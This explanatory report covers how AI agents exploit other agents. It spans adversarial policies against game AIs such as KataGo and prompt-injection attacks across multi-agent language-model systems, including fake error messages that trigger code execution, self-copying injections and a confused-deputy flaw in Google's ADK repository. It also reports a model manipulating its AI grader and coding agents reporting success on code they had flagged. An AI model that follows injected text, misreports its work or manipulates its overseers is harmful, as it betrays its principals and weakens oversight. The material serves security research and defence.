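# How AI agents are exploited by other AI agents

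## What it means for one AI agent to exploit another

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. The actions may be moves in a game, messages to another party, or tool calls (requests for other software to do something, such as search a database or send a payment). Most agents act for a person or organisation, called the agent's principal. One agent exploits another when it benefits from a weakness in how the other chooses its actions, usually to the detriment of the other's principal.

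A buying agent whose principal wants a used bicycle for under $100 might meet an agent on an online marketplace that sells bicycles for someone else. The buying agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next message or offer in each situation. If the selling agent tries to make the buying agent overpay, or to find out how much its principal could pay, the selling agent is the adversary and the buying agent is the victim. The adversary may be serving its own principal or be controlled by an outside attacker. The terms "adversary" and "victim" describe the agents' roles in the encounter, whatever their motives.

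AI agents already trade with each other on people's behalf. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company let copies of its Claude model buy and sell their belongings. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human approved any of them. In parallel runs of the same market, people whose agents used a weaker model got worse prices and did not notice. Anthropic had not designed the market to be adversarial, but it was concerned that agents in future markets could be attacked.

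### The Cooperative AI Foundation's account

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), an early and wide-ranging report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the dangers of interacting agents into three failure modes and seven risk factors. The failure modes are miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, in which agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some and worse for none; and collusion, in which agents cooperate where nobody wants them to, for instance to fix prices. The risk factors, which can lead to these failures, are information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that a group has and its members lack), and multi-agent security.

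Exploitation of agents is a multi-agent security problem, because security work tries to protect a system from harm, while safety work tries to keep the system from causing it. Hammond and colleagues give six examples of multi-agent security problems: swarm attacks, attacks that combine agents with different abilities, social engineering at scale, vulnerable AI agents, cascading security failures, and undetectable threats.

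A buying agent is of little use unless it knows its principal's address and price limit and has permission to spend money. An attacker can try to make the agent reveal any private information it can read, or take any action it is permitted to take, including ones its principal would reject. Hammond and colleagues therefore describe agents as "vulnerable extensions of their principals". An agent can pursue exactly the goal its principal set and still leak the information or lose the money, so giving agents the right goals is not enough to prevent these harms.

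The same reasoning applies to agents that supervise other agents. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, a language model trained on documents about manipulating AI systems sometimes tried to manipulate the AI that graded its writing, without being told to.

A human swindler could also attack a buying agent, but Hammond and colleagues argue that an adversary agent adds a different risk, since developers usually test for malicious human users before release. Such an agent could learn a victim's weaknesses through repeated interaction, and whoever deployed it might gain money or political advantage. This was mostly a forecast when they wrote, and they cite only one study, on simulated robots, for the claim about learned weaknesses.

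They propose four kinds of remedy:

- **Secure interaction protocols** would set rules for how agents communicate, limit the resources an agent can reach, and allow operators to isolate an agent that an attacker has taken over.
- **Monitoring and threat detection** would use tamper-evident logs and permanent agent identifiers to pick out suspicious patterns across a network, at some risk to the privacy of principals.
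- **Multi-agent adversarial testing** would set agents against each other, for example to find out whether one can extract information from another.
- **Sociotechnical defences** include security standards from regulators, responsibility for organisations that deploy insecure systems, and the sharing of information about weaknesses.

Hammond and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, developers of state-of-the-art models ran security tests only on individual systems. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues argue that such tests are not enough because security is non-compositional, meaning that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system through their interactions.

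Some multi-agent testing has since begun. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes deliberate attacks on a live internal platform of more than 100 agents, each tied to a human principal, and concludes that tests of single agents miss some of the risks. But Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, found only two examples of multi-agent testing in developers' release documents: some basic evaluations that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5, and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena.

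### Three routes of attack

An adversary can reach a victim by three routes, and the bicycle sale has room for all of them.

One way an agent can exploit another is by acting in an environment they share. The seller's agent might fill the marketplace with overpriced listings so that the buying agent misjudges the going rate. It only does what any seller could do, without sending the buying agent instructions or breaking into any system. Researchers have studied this kind of exploitation mostly in games, including Go and contests between simulated robots.

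One agent can also exploit another through prompt injection, which means placing text in what a language model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a selling agent might include a sentence in a bicycle's description that the buying agent mistakes for an order from its principal.

The remaining route is deception or hard bargaining. The buying agent still treats the messages as coming from the seller, but it accepts a false claim about a rival bidder or yields to pressure that a better negotiator would have resisted. An attack may combine routes, since a lie about who is speaking can make an injected instruction more convincing.

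### Why a fixed victim is at a disadvantage

Developers commonly train an agent, test it, and release it with its policy frozen. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that this is standard practice in safety-critical systems, because further training could introduce new faults after the tests. They also explain mathematically why freezing the policy makes the adversary's task much easier.

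They begin with a two-player Markov game, a model of an encounter that unfolds in steps. At each step the encounter is in some state, both players act, and the state changes. If both players are learning, each faces a moving target, because a tactic that works today may fail once the opponent has adjusted. A victim with a frozen policy does not adjust. Its behaviour becomes one more regularity of the adversary's surroundings, and the game for two turns into a learning problem for one:

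$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_v), \qquad a_v \sim \pi_v(\cdot \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a_\alpha$ is the adversary's action and $a_v$ is the victim's. Given the state and both actions, the function $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state under the rules of the game. The victim's policy is $\pi_v$, and the expression on the right means that the victim draws its action at random with the probabilities its policy assigns in state $s$. The adversary's transition function, $T_\alpha$, depends only on the state and the adversary's own action, because it already accounts for how the victim chooses its action.

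The adversary then looks for a policy of its own, $\pi_\alpha$, that makes the following sum as large as possible on average:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R'_\alpha\left(s^{(t)}, a_\alpha^{(t)}, s^{(t+1)}\right)$$

$s^{(t)}$ and $a_\alpha^{(t)}$ are the state and the adversary's action at step $t$, and $s^{(t+1)}$ is the next state. $R'_\alpha$ is the adversary's reward for that step, which again takes the victim's action into account. The discount factor $\gamma$, which Gleave and colleagues set to 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones.

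Even an adversary that has the rules of the game doesn't have $T_\alpha$, because it can't inspect the victim's policy. It has to learn by trial and error, using reinforcement learning to adjust its own policy based on the rewards it collects over repeated play. For example, if a buying agent tends to raise its offer after a third refusal, the seller's agent will routinely refuse three times after enough sales, even if it has no explanation for the buyer's behavior.

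A language-model agent also has a fixed policy in this sense, as long as its weights (the numbers in its neural network that are set by training) and its standing instructions stay the same. Its replies change during a conversation, but the conversation so far is part of the state, so the policy is still fixed. Agents are also easy to copy, and a weakness found in one copy is likely to be present in the others.

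Game theorists have long studied this order of moves. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe security games in which a defender commits to a plan and an attacker then chooses the best reply. The defender anticipates that reply when choosing a randomised plan. One such model went into use at Los Angeles International Airport. A developer who freezes an agent's policy also commits first, but ordinary training does not guarantee that this policy is the one that best withstands an attacker's best reply.

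In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect player, such as a program that has solved noughts and crosses, can keep the same strategy forever without becoming exploitable. Larger games are too complex for perfect play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) reason that their victim must have weak spots because nobody can compute optimal play in a game as complex as Go. Letting an agent keep learning after release does not fully solve the problem, because other agents can then secretly poison the data it learns from, as Hammond and colleagues note.

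### What the adversary can see

The attack in Gleave and colleagues' model needs only black-box access. The adversary can play the victim as often as it likes and observe the victim's actions, but it cannot see the victim's weights or activations, the intermediate values the network computes when choosing each action.

Wang and colleagues allow somewhat more access, which they call gray-box. Their attacker can feed the victim's network any input and read the output, but still can't see the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the victim, such as a commercial Go program, has this access. An attacker can also practise on one agent and then use the same attack on another that it had no access to beforehand.

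White-box access can include the victim's internal activations. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, tested how much this helps an attacker in a simulated football game where each agent controls a team of eleven. They trained 20 victims and then set several types of adversary against them. Adversaries that could read the victim's activations at every step did as well after 5 million steps of practice as black-box ones did after 50 million. At least in this game, where attackers could practise for tens of millions of steps, keeping the weights secret slows an attacker down but does not stop one. Casper and colleagues argue that white-box methods mostly favour the defence, because developers can always inspect their own agents and outsiders usually cannot. That advantage disappears when a developer publishes the weights. They add that a developer who offers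 an agent only through a controlled interface can limit how much practice an attacker gets.

### Measuring exploitability

Exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent wins against an agent than it would win against perfect play. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it for two-player zero-sum games. For one player with policy $\pi$, the shortfall is

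$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

where $v^*$ is the value of the game, meaning the player's average result when both sides play perfectly. The best response $b(\pi)$ is the opposing policy that does most damage to $\pi$, and $v(\pi, b(\pi))$ is the player's average result against it.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A balanced player, who chooses each move a third of the time, averages 0 against any opponent, which is the value of the game. A victim might instead play rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%.

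| Adversary always plays | Wins | Losses | Average score per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Paper | 40% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

Mixing the three moves only averages these scores, so always playing paper is the best response. The victim loses 0.1 points a round to it, so the victim's exploitability is 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1. An edge this small takes a few hundred rounds to distinguish from luck, which is one reason unlimited practice against a victim matters.

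Always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors is itself a bad policy, since an opponent who always plays scissors wins a full point every round. *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on agents that adapt to their opponents in poker-like games, warns more generally that a best response to one fixed strategy can be highly exploitable if the opponent plays differently. An adversary can therefore beat a strong victim but play poorly against everyone else.

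An agent's results in ordinary matches can understate how exploitable it is. Timbers and colleagues used a standard learning method to train an agent on Leduc poker, a simplified six-card version of poker. An opponent close to perfect play won an average of 0.72 a game against it. The best response, meaning the strategy that wins the most against that particular agent, would have won about 2.4. That is slightly more than the best response to a player who chose at random would win.

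Exact figures like these exist only for small games, because the calculation has to cover every line of play. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. For games of that size, researchers train an adversary and measure how much it wins. This gives only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, since a better adversary might win more, so a failed attack proves little about the victim's safety. Exploitability is also a crude measure when the result is simply a win or a loss. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an adversary needs before it succeeds.

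The number has a clear meaning only in zero-sum games. Gleave and colleagues limited their work to such games because even the best policy may be exploitable in a partly cooperative activity like driving. A careful driver brakes when another car cuts in, and an aggressive driver can count on that. The bicycle sale is also partly cooperative, since both principals may prefer a sale at $65 to no sale. A buying agent that never made concessions would be hard to exploit but would often fail to buy the bicycle.

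## Game-playing agents beaten by weak opponents trained against them

An adversarial policy is a policy trained to make one particular victim fail, using only actions that any participant could take. In most experiments, the victims are game-playing agents trained by self-play, which means playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves.

Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, should make the agent hard to exploit, because each new copy can learn to exploit any weakness in the last. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play have been proven to converge on unexploitable play. The proofs do not cover the approximate versions that developers use to train large neural networks.

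### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues introduced adversarial policies in 2019 in contests between simulated robots. Another team had already trained the victims by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for only 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw.

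In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker trained by self-play won 47% of matches. An adversarial blocker, trained to beat the runner, won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner to its opponent by replacing the opponent's position in its observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The ordinary blocker's win rate then rose to 78%, but the blinded runner won 99% of matches against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing the runner through its observations rather than by physically blocking it.

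Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of matches against the runner, so the adversary's success depended on something more specific than unfamiliar behaviour. In a penalty shootout, the same baselines won 30% to 50% of matches, so some victims there evidently coped badly with anything unusual.

The attack worked less well in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of matches against two others, less than ordinary opponents did. The adversary did much worse when the robots had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because it controlled fewer of the numbers the victim observes (15 joint positions, compared with 24 for a humanoid). But a four-legged robot is also harder to topple,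 which may also explain the result.

In You Shall Not Pass, training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost the ability to deal with ordinary blockers. A runner trained against both did better, but it still lost to the ordinary blocker about ten percentage points more often than before. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runners, they found new adversaries that won at least as often as the old one. The new adversaries lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the retraining seems to have removed the original confusion.

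### Training an adversary against KataGo

The robots played worse than humans would, so it was unclear whether greater skill would remove the problem. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

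KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program also runs a tree search to explore possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and more visits make KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits it is already much stronger than the best humans.

The researchers trained a randomly initialised network by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The network learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

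The adversary also used tree search, but it predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network rather than its own, so it planned for the moves KataGo was likely to make. A program in self-play can use its own network because its opponent is a copy of itself.

An untrained adversary that loses every game to KataGo has little to learn from, so Wang and colleagues used a curriculum. The adversary first played an early, weaker version of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, they moved it on to a later version or let KataGo search more before each move.

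### The pass attack

The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and scattered a few stones through the much larger area that KataGo dominated. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too. The adversary won because the Tromp-Taylor rules used in computer Go gave KataGo no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it.

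The attack depends on the scoring rule. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them before counting, and KataGo would then have won. Passing was still a real mistake, because KataGo had trained under that rule and was set to play by it. But the mistake is weak evidence of how well KataGo plays the rest of the game, and it was easy to fix. When Wang and colleagues prohibited KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

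### The cyclic attack

They then repeated the training against the patched KataGo and got an adversary that lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's own. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it whole. This loss is large enough to decide the game under any scoring rule.

KataGo could avoid the loss by capturing the small group inside the ring first, as an amateur would, but it usually doesn't detect the danger. For most of the game, its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

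The adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. It also won 72% of 50 games against the unpatched program at ten million visits, where each move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search therefore helps KataGo, but far too slowly to be a practical defence. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

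The adversary loses to human amateurs, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats them. Game theorists call such a loop non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues take the loop as evidence that the adversary exploits a weakness in KataGo, because an adversary that had simply become better at Go would beat amateurs too. Some researchers had argued earlier that such loops should become rare among highly skilled players.

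Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People transferred the attack much more successfully. A Go expert on Wang's team studied the adversary's games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

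In ordinary play against KataGo, humans get the head start. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match and won the deciding game with a two-stone advantage, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Shin won that game by avoiding fights and building territory, so the match measured KataGo's general strength, not its resistance to this kind of attack.

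### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that 0.08% of games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from hand-made positions that contained the cyclic pattern. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own, one using repeated rounds of attack and defence and the other a different kind of neural network. They used adaptive attacks, which are developed against the defended system itself.

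They also compared the compute used for each attack with the compute used to train its victim. An attacker with as much compute as the developer used can expect to win about half its games, because it could train an exact copy of the victim. Winning that often with a small fraction of the compute suggests that the victim has a weakness.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the victim's | Adversary's win rate |
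|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Retuned cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | Retuned cyclic | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more hand-made positions | Retuned cyclic | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
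| KataGo, May 2024, more hand-made positions | Retuned cyclic | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retuned cyclic | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

(The figure of 10% in the top row differs from Wang and colleagues' 14% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of what KataGo's training cost.)

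The original cyclic adversary never won against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which had been trained on hand-made positions to defend against it. Further training against that version brought the adversary's win rate back up to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. The new strategy was a slight variant of the old one. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then found another variant, with a larger ring, that beat the May 2024 version.

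They also found an attack that involves no ring, which they call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then needs to capture one stone back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had been effectively dead survives. The blunder is odd because KataGo trained under this rule, and its network is given the moves the rule forbids. The gift attack is much less effective when KataGo searches more.

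KataGo and an adversary trained against each other for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played the latest adversary in 18% of its training games and itself in the rest, and then the adversary trained against the updated KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The training also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play, and the final version lost 66% of its games against the original.

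KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players, but a retuned cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5%. This experiment shows that a program with a different type of network can have the same weakness. It is poor evidence that such a program can be exploited with little compute, because the adversary's share of compute in the table is large only because the transformer's training run was short.

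The defences stopped the attacks that KataGo had trained against, and took little effort compared with finding those attacks. They also made some new attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the table won 81% of games against the nine-round KataGo at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training stopped helping, whereas the original adversary had kept improving rapidly against the undefended program at high levels of search.

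Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, but finding those attacks takes a lot of compute. In their nine rounds, it took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. Faster search methods could help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, that doesn't require training an adversary to find situations in which an agent fails.

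### Why self-play leaves weaknesses

KataGo's results rule out lack of skill as the explanation, and the vision transformer's results make convolution an unlikely one. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. In self-play, an agent faces an opponent that is equally strong and judges positions the same way. If both sides wrongly judge a ring of stones to be safe, neither is likely to attack it, and the mistake goes unpunished.

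A comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the mistake rarely matters. A simple method of counting the empty points around a group would give the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a correct but more complex method.

This explanation fits the fact that several Go programs trained in much the same way share the weakness. But it does not explain why the hardened versions of KataGo, which had trained on many rings, still failed when the adversary changed the ring's size or the shape of the group inside it, differences that people find trivial. The networks seem to generalise poorly even from examples they have been given, and Tseng and colleagues leave open the possibility that the fault lies with deep learning in general.

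A more direct test would be to train a strong Go program without ordinary self-play and then attack it. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods designed more specifically to produce play that can't be exploited. Methods of the second kind have worked in poker and the board game Stratego.

### Attacks by bystanders

The adversary in all these experiments was the victim's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained adversaries that share the victim's surroundings but take no part in its task. They tested them in the strategy game StarCraft II and in simulated driving.

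A bystander doesn't know the victim's reward, so it cannot seek the opposite. Peng and colleagues instead rewarded it for signs that the victim was heading for failure, such as damage or delay. A bystander may also see only part of the scene, so they trained a second network to estimate these rewards from what the bystander could observe, using each episode's final outcome as a check.

In four StarCraft II scenarios, the victim agents succeeded at least 95% of the time without an attack and at most 10% of the time under attack. Attacks also cut driving agents' success rate from 100% to 12% on a simulated highway and from 72% to 28% at an intersection. The driving results are harder to interpret than the Go results because a car that gets in the way would make the task harder even for a perfect driver.

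Retraining the StarCraft II victims against the bystanders raised their success rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their success rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. Peng and colleagues also tried PATROL, a defence designed for two-player zero-sum games. In the simplest StarCraft II scenario, the victim's success rate under attack was 82% with PATROL, but it fell to 38% after the researchers retrained the attackers.

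## Language-model agents hijacked by text from other agents

In Go or StarCraft II, an adversary can influence its victim only through what it does in the game. A language-model agent reads emails, web pages and messages from other agents, any of which can contain a prompt injection.

### Why a model mistakes data for instructions

A language model reads its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For an agent, the sequence usually begins with the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request and then whatever the agent's tools return, such as the text of an email. Software adds markers to show where each part begins.

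Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, point out that only these markers separate the parts of the model's input. The model processes a sentence in an email by the same mechanism as a sentence from the user, and nothing in its architecture stops it from following both. In one of their tests, a user asks an agent who else is coming to a networking event. The calendar entry contains text disguised as an urgent order from an administrator, and the agent sends an email to an address the attacker chose.

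Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection, and the attacker is someone who wrote text that the agent reads.

### How an attack passes from one agent to the next

Many systems divide a task among several language-model agents. One browses the web, another writes code and a third runs it, while an orchestrator reads their reports and decides which agent acts next. The browsing agent may have permission to read, change or run very little. But if hostile text gets into its report, an agent with more permissions may act on that text because it came from another agent in the system. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

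Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked systems built with three popular frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. In the simplest version, a user asks the system to open a file in which the attacker has written a fake error message, claiming that the system must run the file to read it. The agent that reads the file reports the error, and the orchestrator, whose job includes working around errors, tells another agent to run the file. Running it gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

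The tests covered four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash), with ten runs of each variant of the attack. When the attack started from a malicious web page, it succeeded 45% to 64% of the time on average, depending on the framework and on how the system chose the next agent. (Simple averages of the reported rates for each model are higher, at 49% to 77%.) Individual rates ranged from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash in MetaGPT to 100% for GPT-4o mini in one AutoGen setup. In CrewAI, a longer attack that collected a user's personal data and sent it to the attacker worked 3% to 65% of the time.

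The fake errors on the web page led systems built on GPT-4o to run the malicious code in 58% to 90% of trials, although GPT-4o never ran it when a user asked directly. Three injection texts from earlier research succeeded at most 1% of the time. Triedman and colleagues conclude that an attacker can hijack a system even when each of its agents resists prompt injection and refuses harmful requests.

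The paper classes its attack as something other than prompt injection because it targets the coordination between agents. This report counts it as prompt injection because it still works by getting a model to act on an instruction in a text it was only supposed to read. The paper also compares an attack designed for these systems with three general-purpose ones. The comparison shows that resistance to known injections is a poor guide to a system's safety, but it does not show that each agent would resist a new injection designed for it.

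A refusal by one agent can fail to protect the rest. In one logged AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, but the file-reading agent wrote some, with a warning not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In several logged CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered the coding agent to run it. Another AutoGen system ran a malicious file without reading an attacker's page. It had described a harmless file, then explored the folder on its own and found the malicious one.

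### Do models trust other agents more than users?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether a model that refuses to run a command for a user will run it for another agent. They gave agents access to a computer's command line and tried to make them install a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. The command came from a user's message, hidden text in a document the agent retrieved, or a request from another agent that had read such a document.

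The July 2025 version of the study covered 17 models. The current version covers 18, and its figures are very different.

| Version | Models tested | Ran it for a user | Ran it after reading a document | Ran it for another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 17 | 41.2% | 52.9% | 82.4% |
| Current | 18 | 94.4% | 83.3% | 100% |

For the current version, Lupinacci and colleagues tried each of six prompts up to three times on every model, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt worked. The 100% figure therefore means that every model failed at least once, not that the attack always works.

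The new figures also weaken the study's best-known claim, that models obey another agent when they would refuse a user. Only one model, a version of Llama 4, still does this. Two others, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3, resisted the poisoned document but obeyed another agent.

Even these cases may not show special trust in other agents, because the wording of the request changed along with the sender. The messages to users' agents and the hidden text in documents contained urgent demands that the model ignore what it knew, while the agent that read the document passed on only the bare command. A cleaner test would have a user send the same bare command. If the wording explains the result, relaying an attack through another agent still helps an attacker, because it removes language that might have revealed the attack.

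### Self-copying instructions

An injected text can spread to more agents if it also includes an instruction to repeat it. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was an early demonstration, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The injected text contained instructions for an agent to drop its task, do something for the attacker, and copy the whole text into its output for the next agent. It also included a note that each agent could add to. To steal data, for example, a database agent added private records to the note, and a coding agent later sent them to the attacker.

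Self-copying helped an injection most when each agent saw only part of the conversation. In that setting, injections that didn't copy themselves rarely got past the second agent in a chain, while self-copying ones kept spreading. When all the agents could read the full history, copying helped less, and in longer chains it made data theft slightly less successful because each agent had more to do.

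The attacks worked better on GPT-4o than on the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4o was better at ignoring them, but GPT-3.5 often failed to carry them out, such as when it did nothing or miscopied the malicious prompt. A more capable model can therefore be more dangerous once infected, even if it is harder to infect.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns in which agents met in random pairs and talked. Starting from one infected agent, the text reached all 50 agents in the largest town in about 11 rounds. These agents recalled only a few memories at a time, chosen partly by importance scores that a language model had assigned. The injected text included an instruction for that model to give the text the top score. Without this instruction, the infection died out after about three rounds.

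Cohen, Bitton and Nassi made a self-copying message spread between email assistants in an earlier experiment, first published in March 2024, which Lee and Tiwari cite. Triedman and colleagues describe a version of this experiment in which the message extracted confidential data in a simulated company. Their own attack doesn't need a self-copying message, because the text only has to pass once, to an agent that can run code. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news item from October 2026, reported another researcher's demonstration in which injected text passed between agents as a routine request. All of these were demonstrations rather than outbreaks among agents in use.

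### The flaw in Google's ADK repository

A case from 2026 involved agents in daily use. Google develops its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, in a public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone can report a problem or propose a change to the code. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a report for the company Pillar Security, describes how an outsider could have used one of the repository's AI agents to control another. Pillar calls this the first real-world case of its kind.

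One agent sorted proposed changes from the public and could read, label and comment on them. A more privileged agent, based on Google's Gemini, reviewed code and carried out instructions left in comments, but it responded only to project members.

Google's team had given the sorting agent an ordinary user account with collaborator status on the project, and an access token for that account. GitHub therefore treated the agent's comments as comments from a project member. An outsider who could get the sorting agent to write a suitable comment could give orders to the Gemini agent.

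Lisichkin tested this in a replica of the setup. The sorting agent at first ignored the injected request, because its instructions told it to apply the project's guidelines for contributors. He then presented the comment as a step the guidelines required, and the agent posted it. The Gemini agent began carrying out the attacker's instructions. Its settings did not limit which commands it could run, so an attacker could also have extracted the temporary token it was using.

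An attacker with that token could not change any code, but could edit other people's comments and submit or dismiss reviews. Lisichkin showed how the attacker could use this access to make it look as if a project member had requested an automated review of a malicious change and the reviewer had approved it.

Within days of the discovery, Google added two more agents with a similar flaw. One analysed problem reports from the public, and the other wrote code to fix a problem when a project member posted a command. The analysing agent used the same collaborator account, so a report containing injected instructions could make it post the command. A filter allowed the code-writing agent to run only two programs, but one of them, Git, can launch others. An attacker could have stolen the collaborator account's long-lived token and a key to a Google Cloud project. Lisichkin could not determine whether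 the token allowed changes to the main code.

Google said that neither attack would have put malicious code into ADK by itself. The attack on the Gemini agent still needed a person to merge the malicious change, and Google does not pay rewards for attacks that depend on tricking someone into doing that. With the newer agents, code had to pass through another internal import and review before it reached the codebase. Google still credited Lisichkin, hardened the repository and removed the newer agents' workflows. It confirmed the last fix on July 21, 2026.

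Lisichkin demonstrated the attack on the Gemini agent only in his replica. But another researcher had already made the live sorting agent post text they had chosen, so at least the first step worked on the real repository.

### Identities and privileges

If the sorting agent had used its own account, without member status, its comments could not have started the Gemini agent. Lisichkin recommends giving each agent a separate identity with narrow permissions, and preventing any agent from triggering a more privileged one without a check that injected text cannot forge. These limits work even when a model fails to notice an attack.

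Limits on an agent's tools depend on knowing what each tool can do. Lupinacci and colleagues repeated their tests on three models with an agent that could only run ping, a program that checks network connections. The attack failed when the request came from another agent, because the victim picked out the network address and dropped the rest. It still worked when the malicious text came directly from a user or a document. When they replaced ping with find, a file-search program that can also start other programs, the attack through another agent succeeded on all three models. The filter in Google's repository had the same weakness with Git.

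### Provenance and filtering

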